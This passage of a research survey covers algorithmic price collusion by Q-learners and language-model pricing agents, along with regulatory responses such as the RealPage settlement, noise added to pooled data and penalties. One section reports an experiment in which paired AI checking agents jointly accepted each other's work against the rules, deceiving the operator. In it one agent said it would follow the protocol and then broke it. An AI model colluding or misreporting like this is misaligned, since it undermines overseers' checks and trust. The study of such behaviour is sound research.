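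Keppo and colleagues paired their language model with a Q-learner that had been fully trained with another Q-learner. Prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. The lowest price at the end averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. The researchers conclude that the two types of algorithm can't interpret each other's signals. Unfamiliarity may be part of the cause, since trained Q-learners also lose much of their profit gain when they are paired with other Q-learners they haven't trained with.

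### Different language models in one market

Lee placed four inexpensive models, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum, in the four-seller market. Each agent saw all the prices from the last 20 periods, along with its own sales and profits. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each.

When all four sellers used the same model, Claude reached a profit gain of 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%, while GPT had none. Like the GPT-5-mini sellers in the other study, the GPT sellers priced above the monopoly level, and their prices never settled. All the agents had the same instructions and saw the same kinds of data, so these differences come from the models.

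Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the models involved. Markets that included Claude, which lowered its price when rivals did, tended to be less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Prices never settled in markets with two GPT sellers, whatever the other model was. Diverse software therefore does not necessarily protect buyers, because one model that keeps its price high can make a mixed market more collusive.

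Gemini raised prices the most but did not benefit the most, as its partners charged a few cents less and took some of its sales. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. By contrast, when Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger model set the high price early and later slightly undercut the smaller one. An authority that looks for the firm that raised prices may therefore miss the one that gained.

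Firms can also change an agent's behaviour by revising its instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) used another language model to revise them. Two sellers saw each other's prices but not each other's costs, sales or profits. After each round of simulated markets, the optimising model read both sellers' full records and rewrote the instructions they shared. Tian told it to give general guidance and not to use the text to pass on secrets.

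Total profit was already above the competitive level at the start and barely changed over three rounds. Prices became steadier, and each seller's own profit came closer to its monopoly level. The improved instructions, which included advice to keep a stable discount relative to the rival and avoid ties, also worked in markets the optimiser had not seen. However, the optimiser had access to both firms' private records and wrote one text for both, which a common software supplier could do but independent competitors could not.

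### What an agent's memory preserves

A Q-learner retains information about its past only in its table of values. A language-model agent has a record or summary of its past, along with its own notes, and a researcher can delete any part of this material. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) deleted parts of it to find out what keeps collusion going after its original cause is gone.

The agents checked each other's code analysis and did not set prices. The rules allowed each agent to accept the other's work only after receiving a complete log of it, but the logs were too long for the message channel, so the agents were always required to reject. A reward for correct verdicts still gave them an incentive to accept. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted, which harmed the operator who relied on the checks.

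Cahyono saved 45 pairs' histories at the point where they had accepted each other's work twice, 15 pairs for each of three models. Each history then continued under several different conditions:

| After the change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
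| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the shares of later rounds in which both agents accepted. Deleting the whole memory ended collusion in every history, while deleting one part usually did not. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy also stopped joint acceptance when there was no reward, because the new agent always rejected. But the experienced agent still accepted in 56–99% of its verdicts. If the reward continued, many pairs began colluding again.

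The collusion arose partly because the agents lacked information. When Cahyono told them that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Better observation ended this collusion because it let the agents check the work properly. Between sellers, better observation can instead support collusion by helping each seller police the other.

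The result on memory may not carry over to pricing. Fresh agents in the checking task start by following the rule, so deleting an agent's memory makes it follow the rule again. Fresh pricing agents may not start with competitive prices. They did not in the two pricing settings Cahyono tried, so neither gave a usable test. The agents of Fish and colleagues reach high prices without earlier experience of the market, so a seller whose memory is erased might just return to high prices.

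### Do the agents' explanations reveal the cause?

Language models, unlike Q-tables, can explain their prices in words, but mentions of price wars don't distinguish markets with strong collusion from those with little. Keppo and colleagues' patient agents often wrote about avoiding price wars when they charged 1.80. A patient agent gave the same reason when it charged 1.65 against a short-sighted rival, and one of the five sellers in the most crowded market also warned of a price war.

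Agents' explanations also depend heavily on the information they receive. Bichler and colleagues found that when agents saw rivals' prices and a full history, 96–99% of explanations referred to the opponent's behaviour. When agents saw summaries and no rival prices, only 3–6% did, and the agents wrote about which of their own prices had sold well. Prices were also higher when agents saw rivals' prices, so the explanations fit the behaviour. However, an agent can hardly discuss price movements that its prompt leaves out, and the change in wording does not prove that thoughts about the rival caused the high prices.

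Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's written reasoning causes changes in its later prices. They returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Passages about undercutting and exploring had the opposite effect. This shows that the text influences later prices. It is less clear that the agent's own text had described the cause of its original prices, since a model may treat any passage in its notes as advice.

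An agent's explanation sometimes contradicts its action. After learning that the reward had stopped, one of Cahyono's DeepSeek agents wrote that it should still follow the protocol, then accepted work that the protocol required it to reject. When GPT-6-Luna agents learned that they had a new partner, none of their 146 stated reasons mentioned the change. Lee treats agents' written plans only as descriptions, citing earlier research in which models' stated reasoning did not match what had produced their answers.

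An agent's response to a price cut is better evidence of whether it punishes undercutting than its account of its motives. Once prices had settled in Lee's mixed markets, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. It kept its prices high even though rivals could usually take some of its sales without provoking a response.

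## Hiding, delaying or blurring what pricing agents see

When Bichler and colleagues hid rivals' prices from two language-model sellers, the gap between the sellers' prices and the competitive level roughly halved. Courts and legislators have begun to put similar limits on real pricing software. The most prominent American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords nationwide.

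### The RealPage settlement

RealPage's software drew on private data from competing landlords, such as signed rents, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The US government sued RealPage in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government accused RealPage and six landlords of agreeing to share this information and to align their pricing by using the software. One disputed feature was a price range based on competitors' rents. The software could recommend a rent above this range but not below it. RealPage denies wrongdoing.

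The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for calculating rents and for training the models behind them. When RealPage's software calculates a rent, it may not use non-public data from properties with other owners, with two narrow exceptions. If a property has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable property, the software may use records from another metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024.

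When RealPage trains its models, it may use other owners' non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. The Justice Department points out that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7% of leases run longer. RealPage's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Any new model trained on such data must not distinguish between any parts of the country.

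A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In a filing from 6 July, the Justice Department (2026) described the judgment as entered. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four, and a monitor will check RealPage's compliance for the first three.

A group of states is still pursuing claims against RealPage and has asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement disposes of them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Renters who sued separately will receive nearly $360 million under a settlement that a federal court has approved, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

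The government's case rested on alleged agreements between RealPage and landlords, not on tacit collusion. The judgment would not cover two landlords whose separate algorithms learned to punish each other's price cuts.

### Advertised rents stay visible

The judgment still allows the software to use public data, which includes advertised rents, publicly offered discounts and available apartments. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, who objected that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!"

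Hepner is right that public prices can be enough for collusion, since Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners learned to punish price cuts by observing only public prices. Under the judgment, competitors' software may still respond immediately when a landlord lowers an advertised rent. But a landlord who quietly offers one tenant a lower rent is better protected, because the software can no longer use that signed rent to price competing apartments. This restores some of the secrecy that Stigler thought made collusion difficult. Danish concrete prices rose after the government published confidential discounts, which also gives some reason to expect that hiding signed rents will lower rents.

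The Justice Department's July settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge specified that data can be public even if people have to pay a third party for them. Data from a subscription service like the one that Australian petrol chains used could therefore count as public if anyone could buy them.

The Willow Bridge settlement is stricter than RealPage's in another respect. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge's own pricing software may not use any third party's non-public data, even old data used for training. It also may not pool data from different owners whose buildings the company manages.

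### What a year's delay does to punishment

Old data can still expose cheating. Suppose the two firms in the output-setting market learn each other's outputs only after a delay of *D* years, and the interest rate is 10% a year. A firm that cheats gains 1,406 in every period until the news arrives, then loses 1,250 in every later period. Cheating does not pay as long as

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^{D} \ge \frac{1{,}406}{1{,}406+1{,}250} \approx 0.53,$$

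which holds for delays of up to about 6.7 years. If the old data are accurate, a one-year delay would not stop these firms from colluding.

The delay needed to make cheating profitable depends heavily on the number of firms. If twelve or more firms sell an identical product at a shared price, one that undercuts the rest can multiply its sales, so a one-year delay is enough at the same interest rate.

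The RealPage judgment's other limits therefore probably do more to hinder collusion than its 12-month rule. A model that distinguishes only between U.S. states can't show which nearby building cut its rents a year ago, and the software can't look up that building's private records when it sets a price.

Waiting a year before using the records also leaves a different problem uncorrected. If landlords' rents rose together in the past, tenants who faced an increase had few cheaper places to go, so many renewed. A model trained on those records could predict that tenants will accept a higher rent even when only one landlord raises it. Hansen, Misra and Pai's sellers made the same error when they ignored their rivals' prices.

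The judgment removes one source of parallel pricing. It allows RealPage to use an artificial demand curve when a property has too little history of its own, but forbids using the same curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. Those owners may still use the same trained models and feed them the same advertised rents, which could keep their price changes correlated.

### California, New York and the European Commission

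Two state laws apply whether a pricing method uses public or private data. One is California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to all industries. It covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. It forbids using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the prices the method recommends.

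New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines data from several owners to recommend prices or lease terms. The law does not exempt public data, so it can apply to software that the RealPage judgment would allow.

Both laws are aimed mainly at shared tools, which can carry information between competitors and make their prices move together. They would probably not cover sellers that each run their own algorithm on posted prices with no agreement between them, as in most simulations of tacit collusion.

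The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a shared pricing tool as a possible channel for exchanging sensitive information. They set no fixed age at which data become harmless, but one example they give is data several times older than the industry's average contract. By that standard, 12-month-old data would be too recent in a rental market where most leases last a year.

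### Adding noise to pooled data

A regulator could also let sellers keep their shared data but make it less precise. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) proposes adding random noise to the demand data that sellers pool through common pricing software. The idea comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide individual records while keeping overall statistics accurate.

Zhang's market has two sellers with no costs. Seller 1 sells

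$$D_1 = a_1 - b_1p_1 + c\,p_2,$$

and seller 2's demand has the same form. Here *a* is a seller's baseline demand, *b* is how many sales it loses for each unit it adds to its own price, and *c* is how many it gains when its rival does so. Each seller knows its own baseline demand but gets an estimate of its rival's from the software. The regulator adds an error to that estimate from a Laplace distribution with scale σ, which means that the chance of an error larger than *x* in either direction is $e^{-x/\sigma}$.

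A seller that overestimates its rival's demand expects the rival to charge more, so it raises its own price. For each unit of error, its price changes by

$$K = \frac{c}{4b_1b_2-c^2}.$$

To represent coordination, Zhang adapts a model of how people reach a consensus by averaging their opinions. The sellers take the higher of their two starting prices as a target, and in each round both close a fixed share α of their remaining distance to it:

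$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,x_i(t) + \alpha\,p^{\text{target}}.$$

They have agreed once both are within a small distance ε of the target. Zhang's formula for the number of rounds needed, if the chance of failing to agree is to be no more than *h*, is

$$t \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(K\sigma\ln(1/h)/\epsilon\big)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

More noise makes the starting prices differ more, so agreement takes longer. A regulator can use the formula to find the least noise needed to delay agreement by a given time.

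Zhang's upper limit on noise protects sellers that aren't colluding, and their customers. Let $\ell_\pi$ and $\ell_U$ be the largest losses of profit and buyers' surplus that the regulator is willing to risk, and let $p^N$ be the competitive price. To keep losses within those limits except with probability *h*, the noise must satisfy

$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{K\,p^N\ln(1/h)}\,\min\left\{\frac{\ell_\pi}{c},\ \frac{\ell_U}{b+c}\right\}.$$

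### A worked case

Take Hansen and colleagues' market, where *a* is 0.48, *b* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.6 for both sellers. The competitive price is 0.40 and *K* is about 0.21. Suppose the sellers close 10% of the gap in each round, agreement means coming within 0.001 of the target, and *h* is 5%. Zhang's formulas then give:

| Noise scale, as a share of baseline demand | Rounds to agreement | Average agreed price | Profit loss that the bound allows for | Buyers' loss that the bound allows for |
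|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.401 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 17 | 0.402 | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 33 | 0.408 | 5% | 25% |

A regulator that accepts a risk of losing 5% of profit and 5% of buyers' surplus can add noise of up to 2% of baseline demand, a limit set by the buyers' losses. Ten times as much noise delays the sellers by only 22 more rounds, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the noise. If the sellers completed one round a day, noise of 10% would delay them by only about a month.

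Zhang's proof shows only that agreement is very likely by the end of the delay, although Zhang presents the delay as a minimum. With 2% noise, the two sellers' starting prices are already within 0.001 of each other about a quarter of the time.

The choice of target is a bigger problem. Without noise, these identical sellers both start at 0.40, so the price they "collude" on is the competitive price. The noise creates the disagreement that it is supposed to prolong, and more noise raises the average price they agree on. If the target were the monopoly price of 0.80, the sellers would need 57 rounds without noise, and noise of 10% would add only about one more. A higher target would therefore change the analysis more than Zhang suggests.

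The model also has no learning agents and no punishment. Its sellers are short-sighted and have no memory, and they approach the target only because the model assumes it. The noise never hides a price cut, so the result doesn't show whether false alarms would make collusion unprofitable. Zhang calls the proposal a heuristic rather than a ready-made policy, which seems right.

### How blurring could backfire

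Sellers may be able to remove most of the noise by asking the software the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. Zhang shows that some noise remains after any finite number of queries, but averaging 100 independent answers shrinks it tenfold, from 10% of baseline demand to about 1%. To prevent this, the software would have to give the same blurred figure every time. But if several sellers received that figure, its error would move all their prices together, and Light and Wang found that correlated price changes can push prices up.

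Blurring can also interfere with honest pricing. Suppose a regulator adds noise to rivals' prices instead of demand data, and a seller in the same market uses those prices to estimate how its own price affects sales. Let the two sellers' prices have a correlation of 0.9 and vary equally, and let the noise vary as much as the prices do:

| What the seller sees of its rival's price | Estimated fall in sales per unit of its own price |
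|---|---|
| The exact price | 0.90 |
| The blurred price | 0.45 |
| Nothing | 0.36 |

Seeing a blurred version of the rival's price misleads a seller almost as much as not seeing the price. The seller's estimate captures only a small part of the rival's influence, and the rest is wrongly counted as an effect of the seller's own price. This error is a bias, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Noise meant to prevent collusion can therefore keep a seller from finding the competitive price.

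For agents that learn only from their own profits, the effect of extra noise depends on the algorithm. Extra noise lowered prices among the bandit algorithms that Hansen and colleagues studied, but raised profits among the Q-learners that Dou and colleagues studied. Both studies added noise to the market, whereas a regulator can usually blur only the data that sellers share. If sellers still see accurate records of their own sales, their price experiments may stay synchronised.

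### Penalties instead of hidden data

Other researchers have left agents' information intact and made collusion less profitable. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of language models run two firms that each made two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each specialised in one product. The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive benchmark, with 90 runs per condition:

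| | No rules | Written ban on collusion | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

In the third condition, a program checked each round's public results for signs of collusion. It first warned firms, then fined them 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend repeat offenders. The agents knew their current status and could still see 30 rounds of market history, including each other's shares.

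The written ban alone made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced the average grade in all six combinations of models. The paper explains that penalties deter collusion when the probability of detection times the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from collusion, a condition much like the one for punishment by a rival. Here a regulator imposes the punishment, so transparency can help prevent collusion.

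The size of the effect is harder to judge. The program looked for specialisation and concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to grade the results. Agents could therefore have scored better by staying below the program's thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profit fell by 16%, but part of that drop was the fines. Firms received a warning, fine or other sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules did not work by deterrence alone.

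Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested remedies on prices directly. Two sellers using DeepSeek-V3.1 played Fish and colleagues' pricing game for 300 periods, with seven runs per condition. Under the instructions that produced higher prices, the results over the last 50 periods were:

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Price index (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
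|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

If both sellers charged the average price, the profit gain would be about 78% without a remedy, 38% with the warning and 13% with damages (before deducting the damages). The warning had a larger effect here than the written ban had in the output-setting market. But under the other instructions, which mention that lower prices bring more sales, prices were already below the competitive level and slightly higher with the warning than without it (1.45 compared with 1.40). With seven runs per condition, this difference could be due to chance.

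The damages grew with each seller's accumulated overcharge and with the probability of detection, which rose with the average price. The sellers saw only their profit after the deduction, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they knew about the penalty. Such a penalty applies to high prices whatever their cause, so in principle it could also work when prices are high because of correlated experiments or incomplete learning, which hiding rivals' prices might not address.

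The third seller had the largest effect. It took customers from the other two sellers, as any competitor would, and its random prices made their sales less predictable. Garra did not separate these two effects. Prices ended below the competitive level for that market, so the remedy may have lowered them too much.

Innocent sellers may have to pay damages. Under the instructions that produced lower prices, sellers charged 2.8% less than the competitive price on average, but lost 1.6% of their profit to damages because their prices sometimes exceeded it. The regulator in this experiment knew the exact competitive price, which real authorities have to estimate while costs and demand change. If demand shocks raised the competitive price, as they did in Sravon and colleagues' logit market, a regulator still using the old figure would penalise sellers for charging the new competitive price.
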